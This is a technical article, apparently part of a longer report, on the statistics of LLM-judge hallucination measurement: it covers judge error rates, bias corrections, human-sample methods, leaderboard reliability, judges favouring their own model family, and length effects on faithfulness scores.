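Let p be the true share of unfaithful summaries, Se the detector's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The detector flags a share Se of the unfaithful summaries and, by mistake, a share 1 − Sp of the faithful ones. The share it flags in total is

f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

In Google DeepMind's own test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a sensitivity of 48.5% and a specificity of 83.3% as a FACTS judge. Suppose it judges 10,000 responses from each of two models, one with a true rate of 5% and the other 20%.

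| | True rate 5% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful responses | 500 | 2,000 |
| Unfaithful responses flagged | 243 | 971 |
| Faithful responses | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Faithful responses flagged | 1,583 | 1,333 |
| All flagged responses | 1,826 (18%) | 2,304 (23%) |

The second model writes four times as many unfaithful responses as the first, but its published rate would be only about a quarter higher. The true difference of 15 points would appear as less than five. Most of the flags are false alarms, 87% for the better model and 58% for the worse.

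Rearranging the formula shows where the 15 points went:

f = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p

This judge flags 1 − Sp, or 16.7%, of responses even when all of them are faithful. Each one-point rise in the true rate of unfaithful responses raises the flagged rate by Se + Sp − 1 points, a quantity known as Youden's J. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a judge with 66% balanced accuracy has a J of about 0.32, and its flagged rates differ by about a third as much as the true rates.

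A system card, the document in which a developer reports tests of a new model, might report a hallucination rate of 18%, down from 23% for the previous model. If this judge had produced both figures and made the same kinds of mistakes on both models, the true rate would have fallen from 20% to 5%. A reader who saw only the reported figures would probably conclude that the model had improved a little and was still bad.

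A detector's mistakes can make the published rate of unfaithfulness too high or too low. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculate the true rate at which false alarms and missed errors cancel out, which is 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Below that, false alarms outnumber missed errors and the published rate is too high. Above it, the published rate is too low, and a model that was unfaithful half the time would have a published rate of 33%.

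Vectara's old rates have the opposite problem, because the main danger is missed errors. The best model on that leaderboard had a rate of 0.6%, so HHEM cannot have wrongly flagged more than about 0.6% of that model's faithful summaries. If HHEM caught half of the unfaithful summaries, GPT-5's 1.4% would imply a true rate of 2.8%, and if it caught one in five, the true rate would be 7%. Nobody has published HHEM's sensitivity on those summaries, so readers cannot tell from the leaderboard which estimate is closer.

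### Working back to the true rate

If Se and Sp are known, the formula can run backwards. Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by Se + Sp − 1 gives

p = (f + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For the first model above, that is (0.1826 + 0.8333 − 1) ÷ 0.3186 = 0.05, which is the correct rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges.

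In practice, nobody knows Se and Sp exactly. Someone has to estimate them from summaries with human labels, and any error in the estimates enters the result. If a detector has judged n summaries, and people have labelled m₁ unfaithful and m₀ faithful ones to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ f(1 − f)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] ÷ J²

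For Gemini 2.5 Flash, J² is about 0.10, so dividing by it makes the variance about ten times what the numerator alone would give. Google DeepMind's test had 68 unfaithful and 252 faithful responses. With those numbers and 1,719 verdicts per model, the 95% margin on a corrected rate of 5% or 20% is 15 points either way, so the ranges would be 0 to 20% and 5 to 35%.

Even with unlimited automatic verdicts, the margins would still be about 14 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled test. For the model with a true rate of 5%, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so labelling additional faithful responses would help most. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot batch to see which error rate contributes more uncertainty, then using the remaining labels to estimate that rate more precisely.

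The correction can also produce a negative rate, which is impossible, if a detector flags fewer summaries than its false alarms alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers make similar points. Its classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%, and the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2% of pairs. That rule is reasonable for a good classifier, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash it would set the corrected rate to zero whenever the flagged rate was below 16.7%.

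HHEM shows how badly a correction can fail when its error rates come from a different set of summaries. On FaithBench's difficult summaries, the open version caught roughly 8% of unfaithful summaries and passed about 98% of faithful ones, which gives a J of about 0.06. Correcting Vectara's old leaderboard with those figures would change GPT-5's rate from 1.4% to minus 10% and Grok 4's from 4.8% to 47%. Both results are meaningless because the error rates come from summaries chosen for their difficulty, and because a J so close to zero turns a difference of a few points in the flagged rate into an enormous one.

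A flagged rate of zero could mean that there were no errors or that the detector missed them all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and flagged nothing in one batch. The paper concludes that such a result puts no limit on the true error rate unless people have independently checked some of the cases. In other tests, the judge found only about a fifth of the kinds of problem that people had identified.

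### Correcting the FACTS scores

The published FACTS scores provide a test of the correction. Averaging two judges' pass rates also averages their error rates, so the FACTS pair has a combined sensitivity of 58%, a specificity of 78% and a J of 0.36. Scores should therefore range from about 42% for a model that is never faithful to about 78% for one that always is. The table applies the correction to some scores from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, treating every failed response as flagged.

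| Model | Published score | Corrected share of unfaithful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 78% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 116% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 135% |

The top rows look plausible, but the bottom rows are impossible. Some of the failures must come from the filter for evasive answers, but it is hard to believe that all of them do. If o3's true rate of unfaithful summaries were 30%, the filter would have had to fail nearly half of o3's other responses to bring its score down to 36%.

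More likely, the judges' error rates vary between models. The judges may reject a far larger share of o3's responses, faithful or not, than they did of the responses in the human-labelled test. If so, the plausible figures at the top of the table are no more reliable than the impossible ones at the bottom, because both assume that the error rates are the same for every model.

### When error rates differ between models

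Suppose 20% of Model A's responses are unfaithful, compared with 15% of Model B's. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches 48.5% of the unfaithful responses from each model. It passes 83.3% of A's faithful responses but only 78.3% of B's, perhaps because B paraphrases more freely.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 15% |
| Flagged rate | 23% | 26% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 20% | 28% |

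The five-point difference in specificity is enough to rank the models in the wrong order. The correction then widens B's false disadvantage from under three points to eight. Dividing by J restores real differences to their proper size, but it also enlarges spurious ones by the same factor.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this failure in simulations and with real judges. In one simulation, the two models' true accuracy differed by five points, and the judge had a J of 0.3 on the first model. As its J on the second model rose towards 0.6, a correction that used the same judge error rates for both models became more biased than the raw verdicts, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often.

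In the real test, two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions in mathematics and biology, and two other models judged the answers. The questions have an answer key, so Fiedler could check every verdict.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
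| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In mathematics, the Gemma judge was about equally good on both models' answers. In biology, both judges were much worse on Gemma 3's answers, and Mistral Large was hardly better than chance. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher in biology, and its confidence interval excluded the correct ranking.

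Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for a leaderboard of summaries rather than exam answers, but the FACTS figures suggest that the problem exists there too. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for every model and reporting how much it differs before trusting any comparison. But reliably detecting a five-point difference in specificity between two models would take nearly 1,000 human-labeled faithful responses from each, and Google DeepMind's test had 252 from all models together.

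Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about sharing error rates. They prove that the correction stays unbiased even when the test summaries differ from the human-labelled ones, for example because a larger share are unfaithful. The proof assumes that a judge's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the text is faithful. Fiedler accepts the proof but doubts the assumption. The doubt seems right for summaries, since the same detectors did much better on some test sets than on others.

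### Adding a small human sample

Having people label some of each model's summaries avoids the assumption. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains that evaluators otherwise have to choose between a small set of human labels, which gives unbiased but imprecise estimates, and a large set of automatic labels, which gives precise but biased ones. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets.

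Suppose a judge flags 23% of one model's 7,731 summaries as unfaithful. People label a random 300 of all 7,731 and find that 57, or 19%, are unfaithful. The judge flagged 66 of the same 300, or 22%, so its rate on the sample was three points too high. Subtracting three points from the 23% on the full set gives an estimate of 20% for the true rate.

The general formula is

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the full set − judge's rate on the sample)

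The example used λ = 1, which applies in full the judge's estimate of how the sample differs from the full set. With λ = 0, the estimate is just the human rate. A refinement called PPI++ sets λ to minimize the variance.

The choice of λ matters a lot when the judge is weak. At a true rate of 20%, the 300 human labels alone give a margin of error of 4.5 points. Adding Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts with λ = 1 widens it to 5.5, because the verdicts add more noise than information. The best λ is about 0.29, which gives a margin of 4.3. At that setting, thousands of the judge's verdicts narrow the margin about as much as 30 extra human labels would.

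The more accurate the judge, the fewer human labels are needed. The next table gives the number needed for a margin of five points at a true rate of 20%, assuming an unlimited supply of automatic verdicts. The last two judges' error rates come from Liu and colleagues' 2026 test on RAGTruth.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Labels with the Rogan-Gladen correction | Labels with prediction-powered inference |
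|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, people only | – | – | 250 | 250 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 83% | 2,400 | 220 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 71% | 600 | 180 |
| Perplexity's decision model | 69% | 97% | 200 | 120 |

Correcting Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts by the Rogan-Gladen method would take almost ten times as many human labels for a single model as ignoring the judge and having people check a random sample. GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's model tied on balanced accuracy, but Perplexity's is much more useful here, because when four summaries in five are faithful, a judge's false alarms add more noise than its missed errors do.

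When there are many models to test, the Rogan-Gladen correction can need fewer labels than prediction-powered inference, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Tamber and colleagues counted over 130 models on Vectara's old leaderboard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, prediction-powered inference would need about 220 labels for each model, or about 28,600 in all, while the Rogan-Gladen correction could in principle correct every rate with one shared set of 2,400. However, Fiedler points out that checking whether the error rates are the same requires labels from each model anyway.

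Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled summaries to be a random sample of those the judge scores. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased otherwise, for example when an evaluator labels news summaries and applies the result to medical ones. Both methods also treat the human labels as correct. If annotators overlook errors, as they often did in the datasets that other researchers rechecked, the corrected rate will be too low by about as much as the annotators' own rate is.

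### Whether rankings survive

A leaderboard can rank models correctly even when its rates are wrong. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, and J is above zero, the error formula implies that the flagged rate always rises with the true rate. A poor judge then shrinks the differences between models but still puts them in the correct order, given enough summaries.

Ranking FaithBench's ten models by the share of their summaries that annotators labelled unwanted gives nearly the same order as Vectara's leaderboard. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.90. This is higher than one would expect, given that the open version of HHEM missed about nine in ten of FaithBench's unfaithful summaries. It suggests that a detector that misses most errors can still miss them at fairly similar rates across models.

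But with only ten models, a rank correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.98. The human ranking is also uncertain, because FaithBench has only 75 labelled summaries from each model, so each rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 44% are therefore too close to tell which model did better.

The result is harder to interpret because FaithBench's passages are deliberately difficult and all come from Vectara's old article set. Agreement on hard cases is a good sign, since a ranking that depended only on easy errors might have failed on them. But it is not evidence about 32,000-token articles, and the ten models differed more in quality than the ones now at the top of the leaderboard.

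The comparison is less reassuring for more recent models. Tamber and colleagues run a leaderboard based on FaithJudge, which gives its judge human-labelled summaries of the same passage. Twelve models have published rates both there and on Vectara's old leaderboard, and their ranks on the two correlate at only about 0.4 or 0.5, depending on which preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is used for the match.

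| Model | HHEM, old article set | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 7.7% | 9.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of the twelve models according to HHEM and the third lowest according to FaithJudge. The two rates come from different summaries. FaithJudge's documents are harder, and its tasks include question answering and writing short texts from structured data, so a model could really do better on one set than on the other. Twelve models are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Still, someone comparing the faithfulness of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o would reach opposite conclusions from the two leaderboards.

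Close scores make the problem worse. On Vectara's old set, 37 models had rates between 0.6% and 2.5%, or about five to 21 flagged summaries out of 831. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above GPT-4.1 by roughly one summary. Vectara cited this crowding at the top as a reason for building the new set, which has 7,731 articles. The larger set reduces the sampling margin for a rate of 10% from two percentage points to 0.7, but it doesn't reduce the detector's own biases. If HHEM consistently misjudges one model's summaries, the error would now appear with a smaller margin around it.

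In the FACTS results, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.0%, with margins of 2.1 points each, so sampling noise alone could explain their order, even if the judges made no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead of 4.3 points over the next model is too large to be sampling noise. But if both models had a true rate of 20%, the lead could arise because the judges' specificity was about five points different for one model than for the other. Google DeepMind's test of the judges measured specificity only to within about five points, and only for all models pooled.

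As models improve, the judge has to improve too. Suppose one model's true rate is 1% and another's is 2%, a difference that would matter to a hospital producing thousands of summaries a day. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 17.0% of the first model's responses would be flagged and 17.3% of the second's. Each model would have to write over 100,000 responses for the gap to exceed its sampling margin, compared with about 1,100 if the verdicts were perfect. However many responses there were, a difference of less than half a point in the judge's specificity on the two models would be enough to reverse their order.

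Human labels can settle close comparisons, but it takes many of them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines a judge's verdicts with people's preferences between pairs of models, and keeps its confidence intervals valid when earlier results determine which pair people compare next. A faithfulness leaderboard could use the same idea to collect more labels for the models that are hardest to separate. Even then, telling a true rate of 10% from one of 12% would take about 1,900 hand-labelled summaries from each model, or about 1,000 if they were combined with verdicts from a judge as good as Perplexity's.

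## Whether judges favour particular model families

An LLM judge is often one of the models it scores, or comes from the same developer as some of them. Self-preference is when a judge scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, and family preference is when it does this for other models from its developer. Either bias would make the judge's error rates differ between models, which could put a leaderboard in the wrong order.

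### Separating preference from leniency and quality

For the first version of FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues published every judge's score for every model, so outsiders can test those judges for self-preference. The table gives scores on the 860 public test cases for the three models that also served as judges. Each score is the share of responses that the judge passed, before the filter for evasive answers.

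| Model that wrote the responses | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 72.7% | 87.7% |

A judge may give its own model a high score because it is lenient to all models. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 90.2% of its own responses, 14 percentage points more than GPT-4o did. But its pass rate was also higher than GPT-4o's on responses from GPT-4o (by 15 points) and Claude (by 16 points).

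A judge may also score its own model family higher because that family's responses are better. The Gemini judge scored Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.5 points above GPT-4o, but the GPT-4o and Claude judges scored it even further ahead, by 4.3 and 4.4 points, so the gap probably reflects quality.

Neither leniency nor a real difference in quality explains the Claude judge's scores. It put Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.5 points above GPT-4o, while the GPT-4o and Gemini judges put it only 1.0 and 1.7 points above. Leniency would have raised both models' scores, and a quality difference that large should have appeared with the other judges too.

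A difference-in-differences estimate turns this reasoning into a number. Let s(j, m) be the share of model m's responses that judge j passes. For a judge A, a rival model B, and a third judge C from neither developer,

preference = [s(A, A) − s(A, B)] − [s(C, A) − s(C, B)]

Subtracting inside the first bracket removes A's leniency. Subtracting the second bracket removes the difference in quality, as measured by a judge that has no model in the comparison. For Claude against GPT-4o, with Gemini as the third judge, the result is 8.5 − 1.7, or 6.8 points. On the 859 private test cases, it is 4.8 − 0.4, or 4.4 points.

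Each judge has two rivals among the other judges. The next table averages the two estimates for each.

| Judge | Public cases | Private cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +7.1 | +1.3 | +4.2 |
| GPT-4o | +0.4 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

If the verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about four points for each half and three for all cases. Only Claude's overall figure is clearly above zero, and GPT-4o's is borderline. The judge with the stronger preference also differs between the halves, although Google DeepMind divided the cases by random sampling. Someone who used only the public scores would conclude that Claude strongly favoured itself and that GPT-4o hardly did.

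On the public cases, the GPT-4o judge scored all three Gemini models tested 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4o. This does not rule out self-preference, because a judge can overrate its own model and still rank it low. On the private cases, the GPT-4o judge scored GPT-4o 2.7 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the Claude judge scored GPT-4o 6.1 points below it.

Jacovi and colleagues report that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than other models' outputs. They give no formula, but a comparison of this kind controls for the judge's leniency but not for the quality of the responses, so an unbiased judge that wrote better responses would show the same advantage. The average of the three overall estimates in the table above is 2.0 points.

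The estimate assumes that a real difference between models produces the same gap in every judge's scores, which isn't quite true. In the human-labelled test of these judges, Youden's J was about 0.44 for Claude and 0.38 for Gemini. A real difference that produced a 1.7-point gap with the Gemini judge would therefore produce a gap of about 1.9 points with the Claude judge, which explains only 0.2 of the 6.8 points.

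The Claude judge also seems to have favoured the smaller Claude model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same calculation for Haiku against GPT-4o mini, again with Gemini as the third judge, gives 5.6 points on the public cases and 6.5 on the private ones. But judges did not always favour models from their own family. On the private cases, the Claude judge scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.2 points lower than the Gemini judge did, but scored Gemini 2.0 Flash only 3.5 points lower.

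These scores also can't show which judge was right. The Claude judge may have overlooked errors in Claude's responses, or it may have caught errors in GPT-4o's that the Gemini judge missed. Settling that would take human labels for each model's responses.

### Studies that find a preference

Of the studies discussed here, only FACTS measures faithfulness. The others concern overall quality or tasks with checkable answers, so the size of the effect may be different for summaries.

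*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found family preference in overall quality judgements by models from four freely downloadable families. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families to 194 general prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. No judge scored its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues found that all four judges favoured their own model family, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). They measured this by comparing different judges' scores for the same family. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other judges, counting ties as half. Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others, so the difference was 7.6 points for both families. They chose this method because the gap between a judge's support for its own family and for the other families had a correlation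 of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured its family by 16 points and the Yi judge showed no favouritism, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

That design needs only one subtraction because a judge that has to pick a winner cannot be lenient to both answers. The judges in FACTS pass or fail each response separately, so their scores also need the second subtraction.

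Adding human judgements of quality to the analysis did not reduce the judges' estimated preference for their own family's answers. Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token in their own family's answers as to each token in other families' answers. Adjusting for predictability cut the estimated preference by 61%, though they warn that this doesn't establish a cause.

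*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the study closest in format to faithfulness judging. Its judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on separate requirements, in instruction-following and programming tasks where software can check whether each verdict is right. When a response failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark the requirement as met if they had generated the response themselves.

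For faithfulness, this could mean that a judge misses 20% of other models' unfaithful summaries but 30% of its own. If 20% of each model's summaries were unfaithful, the judge's own measured rate of unfaithfulness would be two percentage points lower than the others'. In the same study, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points on medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective.

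*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also concerns medical answers, judged on overall quality. All eight judges ranked their own model's answers higher than outside judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing which model had written each answer weakened the effect slightly, so hiding the names is unlikely to remove it.

*Play Favorites* (2025) uses a statistical model to separate a judge's preference for its own answers from its preference for other models in its family. GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low.

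### How much of it is real quality or poor judging

A good model's preference for its own answers is often justified, because those answers are usually right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where each answer is either right or wrong. On mathematics problems where exactly one of two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right 97% of the time. When its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced these mistakes.

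Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even mistakes like these are weak evidence of self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

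For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, the first probability was 54%, but the difference was only 20 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

A model that misreads the hospital note and writes Summary B, with its reversed instruction, may misread the note again when judging that summary. If it would accept the same mistake from any model, it has no self-preference by this definition.

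A leaderboard could still be unfair. If models from one family tend to misread sources in the same way, a judge from that family will miss their errors more often than other models' errors. The published rates would favour that family whatever the cause. Roytburg and colleagues' matching rule also allows the replacement answer to come from the judge's own family, which could hide a family preference. Their study is therefore better evidence against self-recognition than against unfair rankings.

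Their tests on news summaries, which again concerned overall quality, found no self-preference. When their own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave it a 47% to 50% chance of winning, which was 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the chance they gave other models' worse summaries. Each test used 59 to 173 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summary was worse.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a consensus of three outside models to estimate quality. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's, while Llama gave them 50.0%. The consensus gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen underrated its own answers, even though the gap between the two judges looks like mild self-preference by one or both. The consensus agreed with people on only 74 of 100 comparisons, which is a weak basis for measuring a bias of two points. Small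 models had much larger biases. In these comparisons of helpfulness, Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated its own answers by 42 points, compared with two points for the 14-billion-parameter version.

Another approach is to compare answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers to general questions, then asked 20 other models to choose between answers with nearly equal scores. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time. When both answers came from other models, these two judges chose an arbitrarily designated answer in both orders 43% and 42% of the time, respectively. On this measure, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

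However, that baseline cannot rise much above 50%, because only one answer in a pair can win. It corrects for judges that change their verdict when the order changes, but not for stylistic preferences. A judge that writes detailed answers and favours them regardless of who wrote them would appear to favour itself. Measuring self-preference properly would require other judges' verdicts on the same pairs.

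The newest test on summaries, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), found no sign of a judge favouring its own summaries. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian at matched lengths, and four judges picked the better summary in each pair. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, was both a writer and a judge. When the judges had to pick a winner and read the article first, GPT-OSS-120b gave its own summaries a win rate of 55.1%, and the other three judges gave them 55.3%. In the other three versions of the test, the difference was between −1.5 and +0.1 points.

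Two of those other judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, also come from OpenAI. If they favoured OpenAI's summaries too, the comparison would understate the preference it was meant to find. The margin of error on each difference is about three points, so the test could also have missed an effect as small as Llama's in the study by Awuni and colleagues. Zarei and colleagues describe this as a null result for their setting, not as evidence against self-preference in general.

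In their results, GPT-4o-mini gave Qwen3-235B's summaries a win rate 13 to 16 points above the other judges' average, although the two models come from different companies. A judge can therefore strongly favour a model for reasons unrelated to family, and a test that covers only a judge's own family would miss this.

These studies disagree partly over definitions. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether authorship itself changes a judge's verdict, while a leaderboard operator needs to know whether a judge's errors favour some models for any reason. The FACTS scores suggest that this broader bias can shift faithfulness scores by several points. But the estimates vary too much between judges, and even between halves of the same test, to apply one judge's correction to another.

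### Whether trained classifiers inherit a preference

A trained classifier such as HHEM or MiniCheck writes no summaries, so it cannot favour its own. It could still favour or penalise a model family if it was trained on text or labels from that family's models.

A judge could come to favour some model families because of their writing style, among other reasons. In HaluEval, GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong answers. A classifier trained on that set could learn to flag GPT-3.5's style instead of checking the source, which would penalise models that write similarly. MiniCheck's training data partly protects against this by pairing the same claim with documents that support it and documents that don't, so the claim's style doesn't reveal the label.

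The labels could still be biased towards GPT models, because GPT-4 checked them. If GPT-4 tends to accept a certain weak inference, MiniCheck may learn to accept it too, and summaries by GPT models that make the same inference would pass more often.

No study discussed here tested whether a classifier favours particular model families. Chen, Wang and colleagues provide the nearest evidence. They trained two different kinds of model on the same data and found that self-preference fell in both. Rewriting the answers in a uniform style also reduced the bias, from 18.7 to 7.2 points for one small Llama model. Training data and style can therefore affect which answers a judge favours, but these judges were general language models comparing answers for helpfulness.

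Researchers could use FaithBench's human labels to compare a classifier's error rates between model families, but the benchmark has only about 20 clearly faithful summaries per model. If a classifier passed 90% of them, the margin of error on its specificity for that model would be about 13 points, larger than most of the preferences reported for LLM judges.

### Mixed panels as a remedy

Averaging scores from different developers' judges dilutes each judge's preference. On the public FACTS cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would rank first of nine models if Claude were the only judge, but it ranks fourth with either of the other two judges and on the average of all three. Across all cases, the Claude judge seems to favour Claude by 4.2 points, which adds only 1.4 points to the three-judge average. Removing all three estimated preferences would not change the order of the three judge models.

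That panel had one judge from each of the three developers it ranked. If all three judges had favoured their own families equally, every family would have gained the same amount.

The second version is less balanced, because its two judges come from Google and OpenAI, but *The FACTS Leaderboard* ranks models from four developers. If each judge favoured its own family by six points, averaging the two judges' scores would give models from Google and OpenAI three extra points and models from Anthropic and xAI none.

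Google and OpenAI models have the four highest faithfulness scores, with the two judges in second and third place, but a preference of six points would not explain most of their lead. GPT-5 scored 7.5 points above Claude Opus 4.5, the best model from another developer, so the GPT-5 judge would have to favour its family by 15 points to account for the whole gap. OpenAI models also have the two lowest scores, so having a judge on the panel doesn't guarantee a developer good results. Closer comparisons are less secure. GPT-5 mini scored 2.2 points above Claude Sonnet 4, and a preference of 4.4 points would be enough to produce that lead.

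When Google DeepMind chose the new judges, the only Claude model in the published comparison was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, which did worse than nearly all the other candidates. Leaving it out was reasonable given its accuracy, but testing a newer Claude model might have led to a more balanced panel without reducing accuracy.

Another option is to stop judges from scoring models from their own family, but a simple form of this rule would make FACTS worse. The table shows how it would change the scores from the first version of FACTS on all 1,719 cases.

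| Model | Average of all three judges | Average without its own judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 79.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 82.8% |

The order reverses because GPT-4o, the strictest judge, no longer scores its own responses, while the other two models each lose a more lenient judge. An operator would first have to adjust for each judge's leniency. Using only judges from developers with no models on the leaderboard would avoid the problem, if good enough such judges exist.

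Pombal and colleagues found that combining several judges reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four judges with panels in which one judge came from the same family as one of the two models being compared, and 18.5% of the outcomes changed. Even a balanced panel can't correct an error that all its judges share. Prediction-powered inference can correct both self-preference and shared errors because it uses human labels for each model.

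### When a developer runs the leaderboard

Google DeepMind built FACTS and scores its own models on it. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest overall score in the suite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score for faithfulness. This conflict of interest would exist even if the judges had no preference, because Google DeepMind chooses the documents, the requests, the judges and the wording of their prompts. Several combinations of judge and prompt were almost tied, so choosing a different one could have helped some models and hurt others.

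The published methods show no sign that Google DeepMind made these choices to help Gemini. At least one choice probably hurt Gemini, because the suite's web-search test excludes every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. The general-knowledge test uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its only judge, but the developers compared that judge with a panel that also included o3 and Grok 4 and reported the same relative rankings.

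Kaggle runs the evaluations, which keeps individual model developers from submitting their own results, but Google owns Kaggle. Outsiders also can't inspect the private half of the test cases. They could at least check the first version for self-preference, because it gave each judge's scores separately. The second version's results table gives only the combined score, so the published figures no longer allow that check.

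## How length, wording and prior knowledge change the score

Even a detector with no bias toward any developer can score one model higher than another when their summaries are equally faithful. Some models write longer summaries, use different wording or add more background, and each of these differences can change the score.

### Longer summaries have more chances to fail

FACTS Grounding fails a response for a single unsupported claim, as does any detector that requires every claim to pass. If the source supports each claim with probability s, and errors are independent, then a summary with n claims is faithful with probability

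P(faithful) = sⁿ

At 98% support per claim, 90% of five-claim summaries are faithful, but only 67% of 20-claim summaries are.

A detector's false alarms compound in the same way. Suppose it checks each claim separately, catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 3% of supported ones. It then flags about 4.5% of all claims, and nearly two thirds of those flags are mistakes. The table shows the results when one flagged claim fails the whole summary.

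| | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that are unfaithful | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| Summaries flagged | 21% | 37% | 61% |
| Sensitivity on whole summaries | 83% | 86% | 90% |
| Specificity on whole summaries | 86% | 74% | 54% |

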